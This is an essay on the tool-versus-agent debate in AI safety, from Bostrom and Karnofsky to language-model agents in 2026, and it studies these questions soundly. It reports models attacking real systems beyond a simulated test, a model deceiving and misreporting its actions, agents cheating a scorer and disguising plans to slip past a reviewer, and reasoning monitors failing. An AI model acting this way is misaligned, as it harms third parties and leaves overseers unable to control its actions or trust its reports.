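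Even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as requests for a mathematical proof. Where checking takes a lot of work, people can check a random sample. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 100 has more than a 99% chance of containing at least one error. But people can't use sampling to judge answers they have no way to check, because a deceptive oracle could answer the checkable questions correctly and lie about the rest.

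Bostrom also suggested putting the same question to several oracles with different code and information, and showing people the answer only if all the oracles agree. Oracles that cannot communicate would find it hard to settle on the same lie, because there are many possible lies but only one truth. They could still agree on a false answer if they shared a mistaken source.

An oracle that worked perfectly would give its operator enormous power. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky had worried about people using abilities that no human could have invented. A Friendly AI would manage the consequences itself, but an oracle would leave them to the person who asked, unless it shared her values well enough to warn her.

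### One request, four machines

Bostrom compared oracles with three other types of system. The table shows how each might respond if the mayor asks it to protect her town from floods.

| Type | What it is for | What it does with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answering questions | Tells her that raising the levees is the best plan, then stops |
| Genie | Carrying out one command at a time | Raises the levees, then waits for her next command |
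| Sovereign | Pursuing a broad aim indefinitely, on its own | Treats floods as one part of looking after the valley, may have raised the levees before she asked, and keeps working afterwards |
| Tool | Computing results, with no goal designed into it | Scores her plans and displays the scores, as a spreadsheet adds up a column |

An oracle and a tool might give a user the same page of text. The word "oracle" describes a system's output, and the system could be either an agent confined to answering questions or a program with no goals. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, placed the types of AI on two separate scales, one for how far a system pursues goals and one for how much say people have in what it does.

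Oracles, genies and sovereigns can each stand in for the others. A genie works as an oracle if its only commands are to answer questions, and an oracle can give step-by-step instructions or even write the source code for a genie. A sovereign could have the goal of obeying the commands people would have given a genie. Bostrom concluded that the types differ less in what they could achieve than in which safeguards suit them. Designers can isolate an oracle and limit the scope of its goals. Isolating a genie is much harder, since a genie told to raise levees, for example, needs access to them, and neither safeguard suits a sovereign.

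Bostrom thought that an owner's ability to tell a genie to stop made it safer than a sovereign only when the failure was harmless. If finishing a task, such as building levees, has become the genie's own goal, it will disregard an order to stop.

The genie could instead describe the likely results and ask for confirmation before acting. Grace doubted that this preview would help much if the genie had misunderstood its owner's values. Yudkowsky had pointed out about AIXI that a machine has to know what its user cares about before it can choose which effects to mention. A preview therefore works best when the genie knows which effects might bother its owner but is unsure whether they would.

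Yudkowsky later suggested that the first AGI should carry out some limited task. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains that such a machine is a genie in these terms. Each order should need only a bounded amount of effort, and the machine can ask its user about anything unclear before or during the work.

Bostrom did not rank oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle allows the most safeguards against the machine, but it offers little protection against a corrupt or foolish operator. A sovereign could resist anyone who tried to take it over, and with a goal like coherent extrapolated volition it need not favor any group. But its designers would have to get that goal right the first time.

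### Can a search turn into an agent?

Bostrom thought that a tool's apparent safety might be an illusion. People trust ordinary software because it does what its programmers told it to do, but it very often fails to do what they intended. These failures are survivable because the software is weak, which is no reason to expect powerful software to be safe.

Programmers who don't understand a task well enough to write out every step can instead write a test for success and let the program search for something that passes it. Bostrom argued that a powerful enough search could cause harm even if nobody had given the program a goal.

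The search might find a harmful plan that passes the test. A tool would only report the plan, but a person who followed it without noticing the problem would cause the same harm. Bostrom's evidence came from experiments in which programs evolved electronic circuits by trying variations and keeping the best. Researchers used one program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without giving it a capacitor, which they thought an oscillator needed. The winning circuit used the tracks on its board as an aerial and picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Another search produced a circuit that distinguished two frequencies without a clock, and some of the parts it needed were not connected to its input or output.

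Biologists have seen the same thing in animals. When they bred flour beetles for smaller populations, the beetles had fewer offspring and took longer to mature, as one might expect, but they also ate one another more often.

Bostrom also worried about what a program might do while it searches. A sophisticated program could plan its own work, including what to try first, what data to collect and how to use its computing time. If it judges these plans only by how likely they are to produce an answer before the deadline, the highest-scoring plan could begin with seizing more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt. A program that carries out that plan is acting as an agent, even though the mayor only asked it a question about levees.

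The circuits are good evidence that searches find unintended solutions, but not that programs behave like agents during a search, since none of those programs planned its own work or gathered resources for it. Bostrom said the searches of the time were too weak to find such plans. The danger also depends on letting the program manage its search and act on the results. Karnofsky's Google Maps AGI works through a fixed list using a fixed set of data, so it never makes that kind of decision. Yudkowsky replied that a program this simple could not search well enough.

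In the discussion of *Superintelligence 16* (2014), members of Grace's reading group questioned whether a powerful tool had to rely on a dangerous search. One member had used general-purpose programs that solve puzzles under fixed constraints. He could pause such a program and predict its next steps exactly, though not its final answer. He thought only searches that people cannot inspect, such as those using neural networks, might produce agents unnoticed. Grace suggested a tool that takes a person's plan and describes its main consequences. The tool would choose its words for accuracy, so it would have no incentive to steer the person toward any outcome.

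A later comment on the same page pointed to research on mesa-optimization, in which training produces a program with a goal of its own. Training searches through possible settings of a neural network. It might find settings that make the network behave as an agent, and the agent's goal need not match what the training rewarded. Developers trying to train Grace's tool could therefore get an agent instead.

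Bostrom advised building an agent on purpose if agent-like behavior was likely to appear anyway. A well-designed agent would keep its values separate from its beliefs, and its designers could inspect the values to see how it would judge any plan. This is an advantage only if they know how to build an agent with that separation.

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong described another route, in which the tool itself recommends being turned into an agent. A good plan uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, and the most capable of these may be the AI. If the mayor asks for the best way to manage floods, the best plan might be to let the AI run the floodgates. If she followed that advice, she would be setting up Tallinn's "master program" without the tool having deceived her.

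### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) describes a machine that acts on its own but chooses actions differently from a maximizer. Christiano called the machine Arthur and its overseer Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the moves most likely to win. If the mayor asks Arthur to dig a channel into the next valley, he has to predict what Hugh would think after studying the plan for several hours. Hugh would probably find the village by then, so Arthur doesn't dig. An agent that maximized the mayor's score would dig, and a tool would leave the decision to her.

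Arthur can do only what looks good to both him and Hugh, so he is less capable if Hugh judges poorly. But Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so he can oversee many such machines without spending any time on it. The imagined Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and as much time as he needs. He could rate each small step in Arthur's thinking, such as which chess positions to examine next, and the combined result could be much more intelligent than Hugh. Arthur could then help design a better overseer for a more capable successor.

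Christiano expected this design to fail gently. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly, and people would notice and correct the problem. By contrast, a maximizer with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

Hugh still has to choose his ratings well. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for crossing a bridge that collapses, 1 for crossing safely and 0.9 for a detour, crossing has an expected rating of about −9 and Arthur takes the detour.

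To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur might need some internal process that pursues accurate predictions as a goal, which raises the same question as Bostrom's search. Christiano proposed that Arthur also choose the steps of his own thinking by approval, until they are so simple that he just follows instructions. He thought the most important open question was whether anyone could realistically build such a system without goals appearing inside it. He also warned that a blind search for programs that earn approval in tests might find one that doesn't earn it outside them.

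In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano grouped this design with machines that imitate their users and machines that learn what their users want done in the short term. He called all three "act-based" because they depend on people's preferences about the next action rather than about the whole future.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the danger from AI. In a published account of the change, he recalled assuming that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry but had not bothered to explain them. He had thought the difference between tools and agents might well be one of those reasons. He dropped the assumption as he got to know people in machine learning and saw how they received Bostrom's book. He came to see AI risk as an outstanding cause for donors.

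This removes one reason for his 2012 position, the guess that the experts had tool AI in mind. It doesn't show whether a tool would be safer than an agent.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

A safe tool AI does little good if everyone prefers agents. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would prefer agents because they do more useful work and because the freedom to act makes them more intelligent.

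Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If human approval takes half the time a trading program needs for each decision, the program can never become more than twice as fast while people stay involved. The faster the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing people from the process. Gwern also argued that advice is usually a substitute for what people want. Drivers use Google Maps to get somewhere, for example, and many would rather not drive.

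The trading firm Knight Capital kept few people in its process, and when its software went wrong, its losses mounted before they could step in. The case is evidence that firms are under pressure to remove people, but also that removing them can be expensive. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the change. Firms can also let a program trade within fixed limits on what and how much it may buy, which saves time without giving it full control.

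In chess tournaments where people played alongside computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among its suggestions. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. This is strong evidence that human checking can become worse than useless. But a chess program already has the right goal, which is to win. The mayor didn't need to be better than her program at planning to improve its plan, because her request had left out the village.

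YouTube is Gwern's most telling example. It replaced a program that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. A lead author on the project called the new program YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state". Both programs only make suggestions, and viewers still decide what to watch, but the new one picks suggestions for their effect on people, which Karnofsky's design was supposed to avoid.

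Gwern even doubted that Google Maps was a tool. He assumed that Google was constantly testing versions of it to see which got the most use, and that drivers' responses changed both the traffic and the data. The route finder could still work as Karnofsky described, but Google would be choosing between versions by how much people used them.

### Do agents learn better?

The second half of Gwern's case was that an agent can be at least as intelligent as any tool, because it can always choose to only answer. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. He then argued that agents should usually do better, since they can choose what to compute, what to learn from and what to try. His examples from machine learning differ in how much interaction with the world they require.

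| What the program chooses | Gwern's example | Does it need to act on the outside world? |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of its input to use | Attention mechanisms, which improved translation and image recognition | No |
| How long to compute | Networks that take more steps on harder problems | No |
| Which examples to learn from | Active learning, in which the program picks the example it wants labeled | Only to ask for the label |
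| Its own design | Networks that choose the structure and settings of other networks | No |
| Which moves to try | AlphaGo, which played against itself | No, since the board was simulated |
| Which movements to try | A robot arm learning to grip | Yes, unless a simulation is accurate enough |

A program can learn much more efficiently when it chooses or generates its own data. To find the lowest of 1,000 possible water levels at which a levee fails, it needs about ten tests if it chooses each one to cut the remaining range in half, but on the order of a thousand if it tests levels at random. AlphaGo became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing itself, partly because it met positions that never appeared in those games.

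Most of these examples show that a program learns better when it can make choices, not that it must be free to act once people use it. AlphaGo made millions of moves in training, but the finished program could recommend a move to someone at a real board. A program makes the choices about attention and computing time while it works out an answer, and it can still display that answer and stop.

The robot arm is better evidence, because random movements rarely grip anything and a collection of them would contain almost no successes to learn from. The arm has to try something, then try variations on whatever came closest. Medicine and engineering also need new experiments. A tool could propose these and have people carry them out, as Karnofsky had suggested for data collection, but people would be slower. So when the data has to come from the real world, Gwern's argument about intelligence depends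 on his argument about speed.

He replied in advance that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings. There are many layers between the two, and a program can do more with each layer it controls. He also admitted that such systems are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that companies did go on to build agents because their customers wanted them.

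### General intelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, disputed Gwern and Bostrom's shared assumption that very general abilities would have to belong to one general system. He proposed that they could come from a large collection of services, each with a limited task, which he called comprehensive AI services. In a 2018 talk of the same name, he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI, without suggesting an agent.

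Bostrom had argued that special-purpose programs could never cover everything people want done, because there are too many tasks and new ones would appear before programmers had finished. Drexler's answer was to include a service that develops new services. Suppose a mayor asks for plans to protect a town from floods. A planning service gets river forecasts from a second service and building costs from a third. None of them can predict how fast a restored wetland would grow back, so a development service trains and tests a program for that. The mayor then compares the plans and picks one. The collection can take on new kinds of work, but no part of it has the job of protecting the town regardless of the consequences.

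AI research also consists of tasks, such as writing code, designing experiments and testing programs. As services take over more of these tasks, AI could improve faster and faster without any program rewriting itself. This resembles Hanson's UberTool, with a whole industry in place of one company. Drexler expected people to build many agents as products for particular jobs, but he did not think they would drive progress.

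Gwern's argument about speed is an obvious objection, since replacing the mayor with a program could make decisions faster. Drexler distinguished research on AI itself from its use in the world, and argued that people could guide and monitor the research without taking part in its fastest steps. He also thought competition gave people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. Amdahl's law supports this. If services work on a plan for 29 days and the mayor spends one day choosing, removing her shortens the process by only about 3%. The objection is stronger if the services can finish in an hour, or in fields such as trading, where each decision takes a fraction of a second.

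An integrated agent might also do better work. When one service hands its results to another, it may leave out something the next one needs, whereas a single system trained on the whole job could learn what matters at every stage. Drexler replied that such training is powerful but suits tasks with clear limits, and that broad abilities are best built by combining focused ones. He added that a service with a limited task can still have broad knowledge. For example, a program that only translates might need to know a great deal about physics, law and gossip to do it well. Nobody had built either kind of system at the level they were discussing, so neither side could compare results.

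A harder objection is that buyers do not always want a service. Someone who wants to be rich might pay a lot for an agent that earns money by any available means without supervision. Drexler argued that general agents offer no compelling value over services, but his claim is mainly about what people could accomplish with each. An owner might still prefer to leave the whole business to a machine, even if services could do every part of it equally well.

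Drexler also argued that good advice need not be manipulative. He distinguished judging a plan by its results from judging a report by its effect on the reader, as a Less Wrong commenter had in 2011 and as Grace did in her notes on tools. He conceded that competition might still favor systems with perversely appealing messages, as YouTube's experience suggests.

Drexler thought his model carried many risks. Services could help bad actors, produce addictive products, and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also left open how to keep a collection of services from starting to act like an agent. But he expected any such agent to appear in a world that already had superintelligent services, which people could use to defend themselves. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* makes a related point in defense of tool research. Anyone who can build a safe AGI can probably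 use the same methods to build an unsafe agent, so this danger is hardly specific to tools.

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his general model fitted events quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

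## How language models became agents, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model whose only function was to continue text. Six years later, companies were using descendants of such models to run experiments and write software for hours without help. Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky had described this route in 2012. Yudkowsky expected a planner with a utility function, and Karnofsky expected something like Google Maps with a much better prediction function.

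### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for every word or fragment that could come next. After "To keep the river out, the town raised its", it might give "levees" 60% and "taxes" 5%. A program picks one of these, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. In this form the model resembles Karnofsky's tool because it computes something and displays it, but it doesn't score a list of plans. If it recommends raising the levees, it does so because such advice tends to follow such a question.

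Developers turn the model into an agent with a second program that treats some of its output as commands. In outline:

```
text = task + descriptions of the available tools
repeat:
    output = model(text)
    text = text + output
    if output requests a tool:
        result = run the tool
        text = text + result
    otherwise:
        show output to the user and stop
```

The tools might include a search engine, a file editor and a command line. Suppose the river town's engineer asks why the flood-forecasting software keeps crashing. The model's first output requests the error log, and the loop fetches it. Its next outputs are commands to open the file named in the log, change a line and run the software's tests. If a test fails, the loop adds the error message to the text, and the model takes it into account in its next attempt.

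This is almost exactly the "master program" that Tallinn had warned could turn a tool into an agent. He was right that the loop would be trivial to write and that people would write it. In 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, a programmer published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran the model in such a loop. The loop let the model act, but the program often got stuck or repeated itself.

Further training did that through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an automatic check scores each attempt. Say it tries eight times to repair the forecasting software, and two of the repairs pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. One common method credits each attempt with its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. It then adjusts the network to make the outputs in the successful attempts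 more likely and the others less likely. After many thousands of tasks, the model has learned to plan, check its work and try something else when a step fails.

Training changes the tool itself, whereas Tallinn had imagined a tool that stayed the same inside the loop. The trained model produces an output partly because similar outputs scored well. Karnofsky had argued that a tool would have no reason to deceive, since none of its code compares an honest report with a misleading one. Reinforcement learning does compare them whenever the wording of a report affects the score. An attempt that rewrites the test instead of repairing the software also receives +0.75, unless the check detects the change.

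### Two early verdicts

Gwern returned to the dispute in late 2021 and wrote that his case against tool AI still basically stood. He had expected the promise that humans would authorize every military drone attack to collapse within years, and he thought it had. His new argument came from models like GPT-3. He now thought the line between tools and agents was slippery and that agency, like security holes in software, appears by default in capable systems and is hard to keep out.

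Later events support him only in part. It took little to turn language models into agents, but developers did it on purpose, by writing the loops and paying for the training. Their success doesn't show that agency would also appear in a system whose designers were trying to exclude it, such as the later proposed Scientist AI.

In a 2023 discussion among effective altruists, one participant thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because single systems were useful for many more things than the tool camp would have predicted but were also "extremely non-agentic". The participant was tempted to call it a draw, but noted that Karnofsky had argued only that AI need not be an agent, which seemed to fit the systems of the time. Another participant replied that AI was heading toward agents by default, but would admit to having been very wrong if, in five years, the best systems were still basically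 autocomplete and unable to take long series of actions without people, even though nobody had coordinated to hold them back.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) notes that researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so some of the improvement may come from changes in their choices. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of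 effort to correct.

As Karnofsky argued, programmers can choose whether software displays a result or acts on it. The same language model can answer a question in a chat window or work through a list of tasks by itself. But he was wrong to expect developers to mostly stop at displaying results, and Gwern's economic argument for removing people from the process has held up better.

### Would developers hold back unsafe agents?

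Karnofsky's main reply to Tallinn was that people don't connect software to something that can act unless they are very confident it is safe. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no human involvement between the models' actions.

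Anthropic's confidence was misplaced because its precautions depended on isolating the models. When the isolation failed, the models did not reliably stop. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. An internal research model did stop when it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack. In all four incidents, the models kept to the assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

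Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Yudkowsky had illustrated this gap between tests and reality with his barrel of balls. But the incidents also helped Anthropic find and reduce the problem. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models misbehaved in about 30% of runs. This is the kind of learning from experience that Karnofsky wanted, though 30% is still a high rate.

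Some developers have held a model back. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Karnofsky had predicted that a careful developer would do this. By holding the model back, OpenAI gave up a product that was better at finishing difficult work unaided.

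Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* calls the decision rare, however, and reports that many of the year's known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. In one, hundreds of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Deciding not to sell a model does not prevent accidents while the company tests it. The persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to exceed its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a tradeoff between keeping a model within its assigned scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult.

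Developers have also automated part of the human approval that Karnofsky relied on. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a second program blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic found that this program would have stopped two of the three incidents the company studied in depth. Other monitors, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

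Karnofsky was writing about machines far more powerful than these, whose owners might be much more cautious. The incidents don't rule that out, but they show that a company that publicly worries about the danger can still misjudge what its agents are connected to. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules, which suggests limited faith in each company's own caution.

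Yudkowsky said in 2014 that societies rarely spend much on prevention until something has gone badly wrong. OpenAI's spending fits this pattern. According to the company's records, the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, and it grew faster after the Hugging Face break-in. This also fits Karnofsky's hope that people would correct course, because they were still able to do so after the break-in.

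### Have better tools helped with safety?

Karnofsky expected people to have powerful new tools for thinking about AI safety before anyone built an AGI. People now have such tools, but many of them are agents.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again.

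The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

```
fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)
```

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test has closed 0.3/0.6, or half, of the gap to 1.0. Each problem had three to five such tests. The program multiplied the fractions and took the corresponding root, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scores zero. This stops an agent from winning by making progress on only one version of the problem.

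The best method for each of the ten problems also worked on a test that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

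The comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best favors lucky scores. The winning methods may also have reduced some of the models' abilities. The models' scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, in several cases by around 10 points, but the samples were too small for the automatic check to reject a drop of that size.

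Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. In others, it imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from cheating, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

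One experiment came close to Karnofsky's idea of using one AI to make the next one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because the two models were close in ability, the result provides little evidence about whether a weak system could correct a much stronger one.

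In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied that question by having agents look for ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker model, which stood in for people who might one day have to supervise a system more capable than they are. According to Anthropic, the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by not having correct answers to train on, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the experimenters could score every method against the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have.

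Choosing what to study is harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to rate safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each question, four researchers rated the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only confident ratings and pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the resulting 92 preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Random guesses would agree 50% of the time on average.

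The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they talked. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for ratings they felt strongly about, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by dropping the close cases. So the models were weak at a task for which the experts had no settled standard. Yudkowsky objected to a philosopher AI on the grounds that somebody must first specify what makes an answer good, and that objection already applies to ordinary research plans.

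Agents have also struggled when they had to decide what to pursue. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed both results and rejected them. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and when an automated review found weaknesses, they added caveats instead of changing direction. The trial covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

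Together, these experiments support Karnofsky's forecast for problems that have a reliable test. He also expected better tools to make the institute's theory obsolete. Chen and colleagues' agents worked without any theory of Friendliness, drawing on recent papers about training neural networks. But the institute's theory was meant for a machine that can get around its tests, and none of the small models in the study could do that.

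### Can people read the reasoning?

Yudkowsky had warned that a powerful planner's explanations might be unreadable, or chosen for their effect on the reader. Language models turned out to be easier to read than he feared. Developers got better answers by having a model write out intermediate steps first, which also gave them a record in ordinary language with almost no extra work. The model writes these steps for its own later use, and if nobody trains it on how they look to a reader, training doesn't reward it for making them persuasive.

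The model's written record is useful but incomplete. When Anthropic first described its security incidents in July 2026, it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, the company regretted relying so heavily on what the model had written. Copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence without the earlier steps of the task were much more likely to recognize a real system. Measurements of the model's internal activity also weakly suggested that it was less confident internally than some of its statements implied.

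In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) expects written reasoning to become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, people will have to examine the network itself.

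Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, had hoped to explain networks completely. They first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, then for combinations of neurons. In 2023 they had some success with very small networks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that with larger networks, different teams got different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to text unrelated to religion. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has now moved from seeking complete explanations to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

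*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer methods, which translates a network's activity into sentences. It starts with the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at some moment. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The two copies train together to make the recovered numbers match the originals, which rewards descriptions that carry information about the internal state.

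When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model had recognized a test without saying so, and other methods supported the finding. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description could help recover the numbers and still mislead a person. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main defense.

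Karnofsky had expected ordinary development to supply good interfaces, and for a few years models' written reasoning came close to being one. Keeping an agent readable as it grows more capable now looks like a separate research problem, as Yudkowsky thought. Nobody knows whether the methods for doing this would work on a system well above human level.

### How the Friendly AI forecasts fared

The institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, but nobody has written one into Claude or GPT. Developers use scores to train these models, but a finished model does not check a score before it acts. Its tendencies are spread over billions of numbers that no one can read as a list of goals. In its security incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models had any aim beyond the assigned exercise. In some runs the models tried to stop the task, which a machine that maximizes its chance of completing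 the task would be unlikely to do.

The incidents resemble Omohundro's prediction in that his chess robot would also have broken into other computers to serve its goal. The models took what the exercise seemed to require and gave too little weight to the harm. Omohundro expected the more consistent behavior of a true maximizer from machines that could inspect and rewrite themselves. Today's agents do not do that on their own, so they are weak evidence about whether more capable agents would behave like maximizers.

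The planning assumptions were less accurate. Large companies built agents by training neural networks on huge amounts of data and testing the results, whereas the plans had assumed a careful team working from proofs. None of these companies has a proof that its model's goals are good or will last. Muehlhauser had guessed in 2013 that machine learning would be part of the fastest route, but the institute hoped that someone would take a harder one and devoted most of its own research to it.

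The institute's claim that goals are hard to instill has held up much better. OpenAI wanted an honest model that stayed within its instructions, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse at both than the model before it. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's slanted reasoning and could not find a single root cause. However, it found that such reasoning had become less common across its models over time, and that additional alignment training reduced it. Trial and error, which the institute distrusted, has therefore helped with the problem, at least while mistakes have been survivable.

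Mythos 5 also complicates Yudkowsky's argument that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong values. The model kept repeating a false claim about its surroundings despite hours of contrary evidence, and the claim happened to permit what the task seemed to require. Anthropic's evidence does not settle whether the model believed the claim. If it did, training had not made it accurate enough to correct itself. If it did not, it acted badly despite having accurate beliefs, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

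Capability has so far grown over several years at several competing companies, rather than in a sudden jump by a single project. This is nearer to Hanson's picture of many contributors and many small improvements. However, AI now speeds up AI research. In October 2026, according to Infobae, each OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day. The researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with the company's programming agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Yudkowsky's forecast was about what happens when machines can do this work without human researchers, and in November OpenAI still described its researchers as central to it.

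## Predictors designed to have no goals, 2017 to 2026

Karnofsky defined a tool as a program whose last step is to display a plan instead of executing it. He admitted in 2012 that he had made little progress toward a more exact definition. Researchers who later tried to supply one began with the problem that a prediction can change the event it predicts, even if it is only displayed, because people act on what they read.

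### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose the river town's newspaper has a program that forecasts whether the local bank will suffer a run, in which frightened customers all withdraw their money at once. The customers read the newspaper, so the forecast affects what they do. If the newspaper prints a probability of p, a run happens with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Only a forecast of 50% is still correct after people read it, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Such a forecast is called self-consistent.

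Now suppose the program's developers score it by squared error. Its loss is (1 − p)² if there is a run and p² if there isn't, and lower is better. The expected loss is

```
(0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.8p)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²
```

| Printed forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The self-consistent forecast has the highest expected loss of all. The two extreme forecasts tie for the lowest because each makes the outcome easier to predict. A program that seeks a good score therefore has an incentive to steer the town toward either calm or panic, even though nobody gave it a goal concerning the bank.

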